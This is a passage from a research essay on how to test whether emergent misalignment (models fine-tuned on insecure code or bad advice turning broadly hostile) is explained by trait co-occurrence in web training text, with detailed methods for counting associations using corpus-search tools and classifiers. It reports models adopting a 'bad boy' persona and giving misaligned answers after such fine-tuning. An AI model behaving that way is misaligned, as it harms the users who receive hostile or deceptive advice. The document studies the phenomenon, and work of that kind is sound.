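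Some models do refer to such characters. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of OpenAI's o3-mini rewarded for incorrect advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, and they mentioned personas other than ChatGPT on substantially more prompts than versions rewarded for correct advice. Still, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it will fully explain the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how complete their account is.

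In a web forum comment on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite result equally well. If the model trained on insecure code had remained harmless, they could have said that the theory correctly predicted this, because most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and don't know how to write secure code. The reader thought that surprising predictions made in advance would be much more valuable than explanations of known results.

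Someone replying, apparently one of the essay's authors, argued that the training examples do not look like honest mistakes. They estimated that about a sixth of the examples open a file's permissions to everyone without being asked. Another example, for a medical app, loads patients' insurance details with a function whose documentation has a large red box warning against using it on untrusted data. The replier found it implausible that such behaviour is associated more with good intentions than with malice, edginess or sarcasm. They conceded that a lack of transfer would not have been strong evidence against the theory, but said it would have been "insane" to count it as evidence in favour.

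The objector was not persuaded, because programmers often open up file permissions to make error messages go away, and there are far more bad engineers than competent saboteurs. Even if insecure code is somewhat more common among malicious people, most people who write it are harmless. On this view, a model that stayed harmless 99% of the time would have supported the theory, and emergent misalignment counts against it. The objector conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The replier answered that base rates don't matter if we compare the fine-tuned model with the original, because the theory only has to predict an increase.

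The objector is talking about one term of the formula, the prior, which is low. The replier is talking about another, the likelihood ratio, which only has to be above 1 for the probability of malice to rise. The replier is right about the direction of the change, and the objector's 99% is a fair estimate after a single example. With a prior of 0.001 and a ratio of 10, one insecure file raises the probability of malice to only about 1%. But a low prior cannot offset thousands of independent examples, so the formula without a discount predicts near-total change. A missing transfer would have refuted that version, but not one whose discount could be set freely.

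I think the objector is right on the main point, which is whether the theory was at risk. The replier concedes this, and also mentions having moved towards the persona view partly because of emergent misalignment. A result that helped persuade people of a theory cannot be an independent test of it.

A test on many traits is more informative. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show 24 traits, one at a time, and measured the spillover, which is the change in one trait caused by training another. They judged the persona selection model "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive", partly because the spillover depended on the training method as well as the trait. Their design is close to what a test of the null model needs, although they did not use corpus counts. They measured spillover in log-odds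 and scored each forecast by how well it ranked the pairs of traits.

### What to fix in advance

To test the null model, researchers also have to make several choices before they see the results, starting with how to define the traits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Trait A therefore has to be something like insecure code given to a user who did not ask for it, rather than just insecure code, and the null model should predict less hostility from the course version. This control does not always reduce misalignment. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5 to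 8.0%.

The lift can change greatly with the unit of text. Suppose a corpus covers 1,000 websites, and insecure code and hostile talk appear on the same 50 sites but never in the same document. The lift is 0 for documents but 20 for sites, because chance predicts 2.5 sites with both and there are 50. The persona selection model is about people, so its natural unit would be everything one author has written, but most web corpora do not record which texts share an author.

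Researchers must also decide whether to count indirect associations, and how to calculate them. Including them is reasonable, because a model may well learn them. But almost any two traits both appear with some third topic, so anyone who can choose that topic after the experiment can use it to defend the null model when the direct count is low.

The fine-tuning examples are conversations in which an assistant answers a user, and this format matters too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on certain human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did. A count of topics across the web would predict the same effect for both, so it may be better to calculate the lift only within text that resembles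 a conversation with an assistant, although this leaves much less text to count.

Lift is also the same in both directions, so the null model predicts about as much spillover from insecure code to hostility as from hostility to insecure code. Hunter and colleagues tested this kind of symmetry and found that spillover in one direction poorly predicted spillover in the other, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 for ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because spillover in one model predicted spillover in others fairly well. A null model based on lift alone therefore cannot account for this difference between directions. In the invented corpus, 3% of insecure-code documents are hostile but only 0.6% of hostile documents contain insecure code, so a conditional frequency would at least give two different predictions. Researchers would need to choose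 which conditional frequency to use beforehand and justify the choice.

Some of the change after fine-tuning is unrelated to the trait in the training data, so every experiment needs a matched control dataset. Hunter and colleagues built theirs to encourage "nothing in particular", and the resulting drift is a baseline that the corpus association has to beat. In Nadaf's experiment, training on four kinds of bad data raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128.2 units, but training on a matching mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2. The difference was much clearer when a judge scored the models' own answers, of which 26.9% were misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the harmless data.

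Controls also help separate association from marginal frequency. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that during fine-tuning on data that favoured no particular trait, traits that were more probable at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. Common traits may therefore shift a lot whatever the training data, and a test that ignored this could mistake frequency for association.

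The main statistic should be the rank correlation between corpus association and spillover, after subtracting the change in the control runs from the spillover. The 24 traits give 552 ordered pairs, but these are far from independent because all 23 spillovers from one trained trait come from the same fine-tuning run. A permutation test deals with this by shuffling the trait names in the corpus table, so that each trait's row and column move together, and recalculating the correlation. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often a shuffled table gives a correlation at least as high as the real one. Shuffling only among traits of similar frequency would also guard against the problem with common traits.

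The null model fails if the real table ranks the spillovers no better than the shuffled tables do. This counts as a refutation only if the experiment could have detected a correlation of a size the researchers named beforehand. Otherwise, a weak result could just mean there were too few traits or the measurements were too noisy. The null model could also succeed in general but fail for insecure code and hostility. Researchers should therefore leave that pair out when they estimate *k*, and state in advance how far above the prediction the hostility must be before they call it unexplained.

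## How do corpus-search tools count co-occurrences?

To compute a lift, we need the size of the corpus, a count for each trait and a count of the places where both appear. Rereading trillions of tokens for every pair of traits would be too slow, so search tools go through the corpus once and build an index that makes later counts fast. Most tools match strings of text, so they can count a phrase such as "deserve to die" but not hostility itself.

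### Suffix arrays and infini-gram

The search engine infini-gram uses a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end, so a text of six words has six suffixes. The suffix array lists their starting positions in alphabetical order of the suffixes. For the text "bad code makes bad code worse", the order is as follows:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix | Word before it |
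|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad code makes bad code worse | (none) |
| 2 | 4 | bad code worse | makes |
| 3 | 2 | code makes bad code worse | bad |
| 4 | 5 | code worse | bad |
| 5 | 3 | makes bad code worse | code |
| 6 | 6 | worse | code |

The suffix array is just the second column: 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. The computer can look up the suffixes in the text, so it doesn't need to store them. (The last column is for a different index, described below.)

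Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase in one block of rows, so we can count them by finding the two ends of the block. For "code", one binary search finds the first row that starts with the word, which is row 3. A second finds the first row after the block, which is row 5. The count is 5 − 3 = 2. A binary search checks the middle row, determines which half contains the answer, and repeats on that half. Since each check halves the remaining rows, searching a trillion rows takes only about 40 checks.

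*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to corpora of trillions of tokens. The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the text and five for the entry in the suffix array. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes up about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in two days. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. Counts from separate indexes can be added together, so the researchers could search four corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total.

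These counts are exact, but they include only verbatim matches of the search string. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, notes that a sentence reprinted with a curly quotation mark or a different line break is missed, so every count is a minimum. A zero may also mean that the server was down or the query was malformed. Nik Khah therefore began each batch of searches with a phrase known to be in the corpus, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", and rejected the batch if that phrase returned zero.

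Infini-gram also matches only whole tokens. A word that follows a space is usually a different token from the same word after a bracket, so a search for a piece of code can miss many of its occurrences unless we search for both forms.

### Requiring two phrases together

Infini-gram can also count two phrases that appear near each other. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, which documents the public server, gives this example:

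`natural language processing OR artificial intelligence AND deep learning OR machine learning`

The engine applies OR before AND, the reverse of the usual convention, so a query of the form "A OR B AND C OR D" finds places where A or B occurs near C or D. The engine lists the positions where each side of the AND occurs and keeps the cases where the two sides are close enough, in either order. The default maximum distance is 100 tokens, and users of the public server can raise it to 1,000.

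The maximum distance allowed between terms affects the count. According to infini-gram's *Python Package* page, "natural language processing" and "deep learning" appear together 6 times within 100 tokens and 14 times within 1,000 tokens in the Pile's 394-million-token validation set. The distance is therefore another choice to make before seeing any results.

Listing every position becomes impractical when a phrase is very common. If one phrase has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram examines a random 50,000 of them and scales up the result. The estimate can be badly wrong. For "this" and "that" in the same small corpus, the default estimate is 982,128 joint appearances, while the exact count is 480,107. An error of that size would double the lift and add about one bit to the PMI. Sampling can also return zero for two ordinary words, such as "birds" and "oil".

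Users can raise the sample to 500,000 on the public server, or as high as their hardware allows if they run infini-gram themselves. Downloading the Pile's index would cost roughly $240 at the listed transfer price of about 9 cents per gigabyte. The 33-tebibyte index for the DCLM web corpus would cost around $3,000 to download, plus the price of the disks to hold it.

For very common words, it may be simpler to read through the corpus once. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) did this with OLMo 2's training data, splitting it into sentences and counting how often "in" followed by a year appeared in the same sentence as "was", "were", "is", "are" or "will". It then added one to every count, a standard way to avoid assigning zero probability to pairs that never appear together.

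Infini-gram counts joint occurrences rather than documents, so one long thread that repeats both phrases can add many matches. Even so, *Counting Clues* (2025) used these counts to answer medical exam questions based on how often each possible diagnosis appeared near the patient's symptoms, and got about as many right as language models trained on the same corpora. It did this without recognising synonyms, treating "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as unrelated.

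### A smaller index

An infini-gram index is several times larger than the text it covers. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text by using an FM-index, which replaces the text with the last column of the table above, the word before each suffix. This column contains the same words as the text in a different order, and it compresses well because similar suffixes tend to follow the same words.

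To count "makes bad code" with this column, we work backwards from the last word. Rows 3 and 4 start with "code", and both have "bad" before them. These are the first two appearances of "bad" in the last column. Sorting keeps appearances of the same word in order, so they correspond to the first two rows that start with "bad", which are rows 1 and 2. Only row 2 has "makes" before it, so the phrase occurs once.

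The real index does this with bytes instead of words. In English text, a byte is mostly a single character. To save space, the index stores only every 32nd starting position and computes the others when needed, which makes counting slower. On the DCLM corpus, counting a string of 10 characters takes about 0.4 seconds, and counting one of 1,000 characters takes about 25 seconds.

It is also less flexible. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page, the server accepts one string at a time, with no AND or OR, and searches are case-sensitive. Its advantage is coverage, with indexes for seven large monthly samples of the web, from January to July 2025. This makes it good for marginal frequencies. For a joint count, we would have to retrieve the text around each occurrence of the rarer phrase and check it for the other.

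### Counting documents

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that can count the documents containing two given words. Its search component uses Elasticsearch, whose inverted index lists the documents that contain each word. The engine finds the documents that appear on both words' lists, and the number of these is the joint document count in the lift formula. The two words can be any distance apart in a document.

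A search engine's matches depend on how it prepared the text. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes settings that store a normalised version, an exact version or both. Normalising helps with prose, but it can strip out punctuation that distinguishes pieces of code, so code searches need the exact version.

The tool's other component scans an entire corpus and counts anything a program can recognise, not just phrases. Elazar and colleagues used it to run a toxic-language classifier, which flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. Running a second classifier for insecure code over the same documents would give the number flagged by both without needing a list of phrases, although the count's accuracy would depend on the two classifiers.

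They also found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile, and about half of those in RedPajama, are duplicates. This makes it harder to decide whether the null model should count every copy or count each document once. If a thread appears 50 times in the training data, the model is trained on it 50 times, so the raw count may be the better measure of what it learned. But the copies are not independent evidence that two traits go together, and one much-copied page could produce a high lift by itself.

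### From a model's answer to its training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the longest stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. The system keeps the stretches made up of the least common words and shows up to ten documents for each. A search of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

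OLMoTrace doesn't count co-occurrences, and its makers warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. It could still show whether a misaligned OLMo model copies its hostile sentences from a source such as an abusive forum. We would learn little from finding no copies, because a model can learn an attitude without memorising sentences. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgments by OLMo 2 and found about 1% of the copied tokens in the decision itself and 86% in the reasoning before it. The decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of this difference.

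Exact matching works worse for code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found OLMoTrace ineffective on stretches longer than 15 tokens, because renaming a variable breaks the match. Two programs with the same security flaw often have different variable names, so exact matching would usually miss the similarity.

### Near matches

Soft matching also finds phrases with similar wording. *SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) represents words as vectors, as word2vec does. For each word in the query, it first lists the vocabulary words with similar vectors. It then uses an inverted index to find places where words from these lists appear in the right order. Comparing vectors is slow, but the method does this only for the vocabulary, not the whole corpus.

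*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) replaced the inverted index with a suffix array and allowed extra or missing words. It searched 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text and returned 95% of results within 0.28 seconds. By its hit counts, an exact search for "Olympics gold medalist" would find 838 matches and miss 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist".

The same search also returned "olympics silver medalist", which has a different meaning. Because the method compares single words, it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". For co-occurrence counts, SoftMatcha 2 is probably most useful as a first step. Researchers can use it to find common wordings, then remove the wrong ones and join the rest with OR in infini-gram.

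### Which models have searchable training text?

The best-known fully open models are the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The Olmo 3 models came out in November 2025, and Ai2 (2025) released their entire 5.9-trillion-token dataset, Dolma 3. As of August 2026, the European Open Source AI Index listed Olmo 3 near the top, alongside Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, SmolLM3 from Hugging Face and YuLan-Mini from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence. The newsletter Interconnects also describes Marin 32B, from a project led by Percy Liang, as truly open.

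Infini-gram's documentation lists indexes for the full training data of OLMo 2, but none for Dolma 3. An index for Dolma 3 would take up about 41 terabytes at seven bytes per token, so OLMo 2 is the more convenient choice for now. Researchers can also use OLMo 2's saved snapshots to count occurrences up to a given point in training, as *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) did for country names.

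For GPT-4o, we have to search a proxy corpus, and it is hard to know how far to trust the counts. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts for facts agree closely across corpora. But when Nik Khah counted copies of 747 sentences from six novels in the OLMo 2 corpus and the Pile, the rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. A typical sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in the OLMo 2 corpus and 10 times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in the OLMo 2 corpus and 14 times in the Pile.

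These results are compatible because many different pages state the same fact, whereas the count for a sentence depends on how many copies of one book a corpus includes. Counts of insecure code near hostile talk may be closer to the sentence counts if the text comes from a few forums. A sensible check is to compute the lifts in several open corpora. If the corpora rank the pairs of traits very differently, we can't infer much about GPT-4o from any of them. Similar rankings would be stronger evidence but not conclusive, since OpenAI may have filtered out hostile text that the open corpora kept.

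### A query plan for insecure code

To apply these tools to insecure code and hostility, we could start with a few phrases for each side and a set of safer code for comparison:

| Group | Phrases |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | `chmod 777`, `shell=True`, `verify=False` |
| Safer code | `chmod 644`, `shell=False`, `verify=True` |
| Hostile talk | "deserve to die", "should be enslaved", "worthless idiot" |

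The first insecure phrase lets every user of a machine change a file. The second runs a command in a way that attackers can often exploit, and the third turns off the check that a website is genuine. With an Elasticsearch index, we would count the documents that contain at least one insecure phrase, those that contain at least one hostile phrase, and those that contain both. Together with the total number of documents, *N*, these counts fill in the whole table by subtraction:

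| | Hostile phrase | No hostile phrase | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure phrase | *a* | *b* | *a + b* |
| No insecure phrase | *c* | *d* | *c + d* |
| All | *a + c* | *b + d* | *N* |

The lift is then

$$\mathrm{lift}=\frac{aN}{(a+b)(a+c)}$$

The reply from web text requires only co-occurrence within a website, so we should also count co-occurrences by website. This requires a corpus that records web addresses, as C4 and much of RedPajama do.

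With infini-gram, we would join the phrases on each side with OR and put AND between the two sides. Since it counts occurrences within a distance of *w* tokens, we need a different estimate of the number expected by chance. If the two sides occur *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* times in a corpus of *N* tokens, and both are rare, this is about

$$\frac{2w\,n_A n_B}{N}$$

Suppose the insecure phrases occur 20,000 times and the hostile phrases 30,000 times in the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2. Even with the distance set to 1,000 tokens, we would expect only about 0.26 joint appearances by chance. A single match would give a lift of nearly 4, and three copies of the same thread would raise it to more than 11. Anyone using such counts should therefore read the matching documents and report the raw numbers along with the lift.

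A lift above 1 is also weak evidence by itself. Much of a web corpus consists of shop listings, legal notices and other text where neither phrase is likely to appear, which raises the lift of almost any two phrases that people use in forum discussions. Comparing with the safer code helps correct for this, much as the secure-code control did in the original experiment. If `chmod 777` and `chmod 644` both have a lift of 3 with hostile talk, then hostile talk is probably associated with discussions of servers in general and not with insecure code.

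## Why are associations between abstract concepts hard to count?

The null model is about concepts such as carelessness and malice, but search tools count phrases. To count concepts, a person or a program has to judge what each text expresses. Small errors in those judgments can hide a real association or create a false one.

### What phrase searches miss

One concept can be worded in many ways. A programmer can open a file to everyone with `chmod 777`, `chmod a+rwx` or `os.chmod(path, 0o777)`, and someone discussing the mistake may call the file "world-writable". A search for the first wording misses the other three. One wording can also express several concepts. Programmers "kill" processes, including "child" processes, so a search for violent talk will return many harmless questions about Linux. Because these false matches occur mostly in text about computing, they raise the lift between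 code and hostility.

Many texts show a trait without naming it. People can express hostility through sarcasm or cold politeness, for example. A beginner's tutorial that builds a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed teaches insecure code, but may never use the word "insecure". The fine-tuning examples don't name the flaw either, because Betley and colleagues removed the hints that would have revealed it. A phrase search will therefore tend to find discussions of insecure code and miss much of the code itself.

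Co-occurrence counts also ignore a text's stance. A security advisory quotes bad code to warn against it, and a news report may quote an attacker's threats. A document that does both adds to the joint count, even though its author disapproves of what it quotes. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether differences in stance affect what a model learns. They trained small models from scratch on children's stories that included invented categories, such as "valins", who are poor. In one version, the added stories stated that valins are poor. In another, they described a valin who is not poor. The first model preserved the default association in 90% of checks and the second in 17%. A count of stories containing both "valin" and "poor" would have treated the two versions alike.

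Mun and colleagues also examined 199 real pairs, such as "airplanes" and "fast", in the training data of Pythia and OLMo 3. PMI was at best weakly related to how well the models adjusted these associations to context, with correlations no higher than 0.14. PMI may still predict the basic associations better than it predicts this flexible use. The researchers used a language model to sort excerpts by how the text expressed each pair, for example as a plain statement or as an exception. One researcher labelled 115 excerpts by hand, and the model's labels matched 95 of these.

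### Choices that change the count

As we saw, the same text can give a lift of 0 when counted by document and 20 when counted by website. Document length can also create a lift. Suppose a tenth of documents are long, and that insecure code and hostile talk are each ten times as common in long documents as in short ones but otherwise unrelated. If their rates in short documents are *a* and *b*, their average rates are 1.9*a* and 1.9*b*. The average joint rate is 0.9*ab* + 0.1 × 100*ab* = 10.9*ab*. Dividing this by the product of the average rates, 3.61*ab*, gives a lift of about 3, although neither trait makes the other more likely in a document of a given length.

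A fixed-length window avoids this problem, but it misses an author who posts flawed code at the top of a long thread and insults people at the bottom. Websites vary even more in size than documents. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes a web corpus of 200 billion tokens in which about 18,500 sites have more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million have fewer. If every site counts once, a one-page blog has the same weight as a huge forum, and the forum will contain almost any pair of traits. Counting by author would miss people who post code under one name and abuse under another, even if the corpus recorded usernames.

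Indirect associations add to these difficulties. To measure a link between insecure code and hatred that runs through cybercrime, we would have to choose cybercrime as the connecting topic and recognise it as well as the two original traits.

These choices give an analyst a lot of freedom. With ten candidate phrases for insecure code and ten for hostility, there are 14,400 ways to pick three of each. Four possible units of text raise that to 57,600 possible lifts, and some of them may support whichever answer the analyst wants. Even an honest analyst who expects a strong association may look more closely at phrases that don't show one, find some odd matches and drop them. A good safeguard is to have people who don't know the hypothesis write the lists, and then report how the lift varies across all the combinations.

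### What classifier error does to a lift

A classifier judges whole documents, so it can recognise wordings that nobody put on a list. But it makes mistakes, which matter a lot when the trait is rare. Consider again the invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, where 2,000 contain insecure code, 10,000 contain hostile talk and 60 contain both, for a lift of 3. Suppose we have perfect labels for hostility, and a detector for insecure code that finds 90% of the documents that contain it and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

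This detector classifies about 99% of all documents correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would get about 99.8% right. Ours correctly flags 1,800 documents and wrongly flags 9,980, which is 1% of the 998,000 it should not flag. About 85% of its 11,780 flags are therefore mistakes.

Among the hostile documents, the detector flags 54 of the 60 that contain insecure code and about 99 of the 9,940 that don't, for a total of about 153. Since 1% of the corpus is hostile, we would expect about 118 of the 11,780 flagged documents to be hostile by chance, so the measured lift is only 1.30. The false alarms have a lift of almost exactly 1, and they dilute the real association.

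Now suppose that the two traits are independent, so only 20 hostile documents contain insecure code. This time, the detector wrongly flags 3% of hostile documents without insecure code, but still only 1% of such documents elsewhere. This could happen if abusive language makes a classifier more suspicious of the code next to it. The results of the two cases are as follows:

| | Equal error rates | More false alarms in hostile documents |
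|---|---|---|
| True lift | 3 | 1 |
| Hostile documents correctly flagged | 54 | 18 |
| Hostile documents wrongly flagged | 99.4 | 299.4 |
| All hostile documents flagged | 153.4 | 317.4 |
| All documents flagged | 11,780 | 11,980 |
| Hostile documents expected by chance | 117.8 | 119.8 |
| Measured lift | 1.30 | 2.65 |

So the measured lift is about twice as high where there is no association as where there is a strong one.

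Even if error rates are the same for every trait, they can change the null model's predicted ranking of pairs. If insecure code were ten times as common and its true lift were still 3, the same detector would measure a lift of about 2.28 instead of 1.30. Common traits would therefore seem more strongly associated than rare ones with the same true lift.

False alarms distort the measured lift here much more than missed documents do. A stricter detector that found only half of the insecure code but wrongly flagged just 0.01% of other documents would give a measured lift of 2.82. This figure assumes that the detector misses the same share of insecure code in hostile documents as elsewhere.

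### Topic and format labels

Researchers have already labelled some entire corpora by subject and type of page. Wettig and colleagues defined 24 topics, such as software development, and 24 formats, such as comment sections. They used a large Llama model to label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels and used them to label the whole 200-billion-token corpus.

They then measured how strongly topics and formats go together using normalised PMI:

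$$\mathrm{NPMI}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}(A,B)}{-\log P(A,B)}$$

NPMI is 0 if the two labels are independent and 1 if they always appear together. Most pairs were close to 0, with sensible exceptions such as the pair "software development" and "documentation".

On pages where Llama was at least 75% confident, the small classifiers matched its label 93.5% of the time for topic and 91.8% for format. These were 86% of all pages for topic and 79% for format. Llama's labels changed on 2 to 3% of these pages when the researchers shuffled the order of the options and examples in its prompt. Wettig and colleagues reviewed Llama's labels while designing the categories, but the accuracy figures don't measure agreement with human labels.

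Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to 23.6 billion web documents in *Essential-Web v1.0*. Their 12 categories include subject, document type and technical correctness. They compared their small classifier with two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random documents. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.71. To check coverage, they also chose 30 websites they had judged to be at least 90% about code. The computing labels matched 97.1% of the pages from these sites but only 7.6% of the whole sample.

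Neither set of labels covers hostility or insecure code. A classifier might label insecure code as correct rather than "technically flawed", because code with a security hole often works. The labels are more useful for choosing a fair comparison. We could use them to keep only forum pages about programming, then check whether the pages with insecure code are more hostile than the rest. Shop listings and legal notices would then no longer inflate the lift.

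A corpus's filters can also create associations. Hojel and colleagues discarded pages with more than ten words from a list of obscenities, but exempted pages that a classifier scored as likely to contain mathematics or web code. Pages with many obscenities were therefore more likely to be kept if they contained code, and this would account for part of any lift measured between code and abuse in this corpus. Comparing insecure code with secure code should remove most of the problem, since the exemption covers both.

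### Embeddings and sparse autoencoders

An embedding represents a document as a list of numbers, and documents with similar content get similar lists. This helps when authors word the same idea differently, but embeddings tend to capture what a text is about more than how its author behaves. Wettig and colleagues used embeddings to group their corpus into 24 clusters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clusters' overlap with topics was 0.46, but their overlap with formats was only 0.13. Using 576 clusters made little difference. Hostility often shows in how people write rather than in their topic, so clusters like these may separate databases from web design but still group rude programmers with polite ones.

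Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem better suited to traits that a text shows without naming. An SAE is a separate network trained to break down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in that activity and often matches a recognisable concept. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) used these features to search for documents. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a document about such loops, whereas the SAE returned one that repeated the same few French words.

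To measure associations, Jiang and colleagues ran each document through a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and recorded which features were active at any point. They then calculated the NPMI for pairs of features and kept pairs with a high NPMI but dissimilar descriptions, to avoid obvious results such as "dog" and "pet". *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* applies SAEs to embeddings of scientific abstracts and also lists which features occur together.

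Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on associations they had planted. They mixed ten artificial texts, such as Croatian text full of emojis, into 990 documents from the Pile. The SAE recovered the planted pairs, but a language model prompted to list unexpected associations was unreliable. In a larger test with 1% artificial texts, the language model listed the link between Croatian and emojis in one batch out of ten, although it listed a link between baseball and slang in all ten.

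In 5,000 real internet comments, features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion. To check such results, the researchers wrote new descriptions of the features and had a language model judge whether each one applied to a sample of the texts. This check used no human labels, and it generally supported the pairs from the SAE more than pairs a language model had proposed directly.

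The method can also find associations that a model goes on to learn. In 10,000 conversations from the fine-tuning data for Tulu 3, an open assistant model, it found an association between mathematical prompts and a feature for "hope" in the answers, caused by the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to write this sentence and sometimes added it to answers about code too. This is a small example of a behaviour spreading beyond the task where the model learned it, but the association was in the fine-tuning data, not in the web text.

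Samples of this size are much too small for insecure code and hostility. In 5,000 documents with the invented corpus's proportions, we would expect about 10 with insecure code, 50 with hostile talk and 0.3 with both. The method's threshold is also too high for our purpose. Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs with an NPMI above 0.6, but a lift of 3 in the invented corpus gives an NPMI of only 0.11. To reach 0.6, more than half of the insecure-code documents would have to be hostile.

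SAE features have gaps as well. In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive where a more specific one is active. A feature for hostility might miss racist abuse, for example, because a feature for racism is active instead. Goodfire, which supplied the SAE in this study, had also removed "a significant portion of harmful features". Some features for offensive language remained, but these gaps make the SAE a poor choice for counting hostile text.

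### The circularity problem

Most of these methods use a language model to recognise concepts, and that model has learned the associations we want to measure. If it has learned that malicious people write insecure code, it may be more likely to label the same code insecure in a hateful thread than in a polite one. That would produce the unequal false alarms in the second case above, and a lift of 2.65 between independent traits.

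This error could make the null model pass a test that it should fail. Suppose a model associates insecure code with hostility for some reason other than their co-occurrence in web text, so that fine-tuning on one brings out the other. If we use a similar model to count the two traits in the corpus, it overcounts how often they occur together. The counts then predict the transfer well, and we wrongly conclude that the web text explains it, when we have only compared one model's associations with another's.

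SAE features share this problem because they come from the activity of a trained model. If one concept activates two features with different descriptions, the pair will look like an association between two concepts. Jiang and colleagues treated pairs as trivial when they occurred together mainly because both features were active on the same or neighbouring words. But this filter may miss pairs that include a feature that responds to malice across a whole passage.

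One of their results may show how a language model's expectations can affect its answers. When they asked a model which features occurred together in the internet comments, it suggested, among other pairs, criticism of media bias and discussion of Russian interference in elections. The checks found no comments with both in a sample of 1,000. The pair may be rare, and many of the model's other suggestions held up. Still, we would expect this kind of mistake from a model that reports what usually goes together in political argument instead of what is in the comments.

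The best evidence against a serious problem is Hojel and colleagues' comparison of labels from people and language models. Two groups of three people labelled a total of 1,150 documents by subject, format, reasoning depth and education level. Agreement between pairs of people, measured by kappa, averaged 0.46 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Agreement between people and two strong language models averaged 0.64, and every person agreed more with the models than with the other people. Kappa between the two models was 0.81.

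The models might agree so closely because they share biases, or because they make fewer careless mistakes than people. If everyone's errors were independent, agreement between people and models should be about 0.61, the geometric mean of 0.46 and 0.81. It is slightly higher, at 0.64, so there is no sign of large errors that the models share with each other but not with people. This is reassuring for subject and format. But people may share the models' assumptions about malicious programmers, and we cannot tell from average agreement whether errors become more common in hostile documents.

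### Blind labels and human audits

We could reduce the circularity by hiding one trait from whoever labels the other. For example, we could cut the code out of each document and label it separately, then judge the hostility of the remaining text. Insults around the code could then no longer make it look suspicious to the labeller. For known security flaws, a conventional code scanner would be better still, because it applies fixed rules and doesn't use learned associations about who writes bad code. Some clues would remain, such as insulting variable names. The problem of stance would also remain, because code quoted in a security advisory looks just as insecure once we remove the warning.

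We can also estimate the detector's error rates from human labels and correct for them. If *f* is the rate of false alarms, *q* is the share of all documents that the detector flags and *q<sub>B</sub>* is the share of hostile documents that it flags, then

$$\mathrm{lift}=\frac{q_B-f}{q-f}$$

This assumes that the error rates are the same in hostile documents as elsewhere. In the first case above, it gives (1.534 − 1)/(1.178 − 1) = 3, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, *f*. If we thought *f* was 0.9% instead of 1%, we would get 2.3, and if we thought it was 1.1%, we would get 5.6. People would have to label about 38,000 documents that contain no insecure code to estimate *f* to within 0.1 percentage points.

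Checking only the documents that the detector flags takes much less work. In the first case, people would read the 153 flagged hostile documents and find 54 that really contain insecure code. They would also read a random 1,000 of all 11,780 flagged documents and find about 153 that do, which implies about 1,800 in total. We would expect 18 of those 1,800 to be hostile by chance, so the corrected lift is 54/18 = 3. With a sample of 1,000, the estimate would usually fall between about 2.6 and 3.5.

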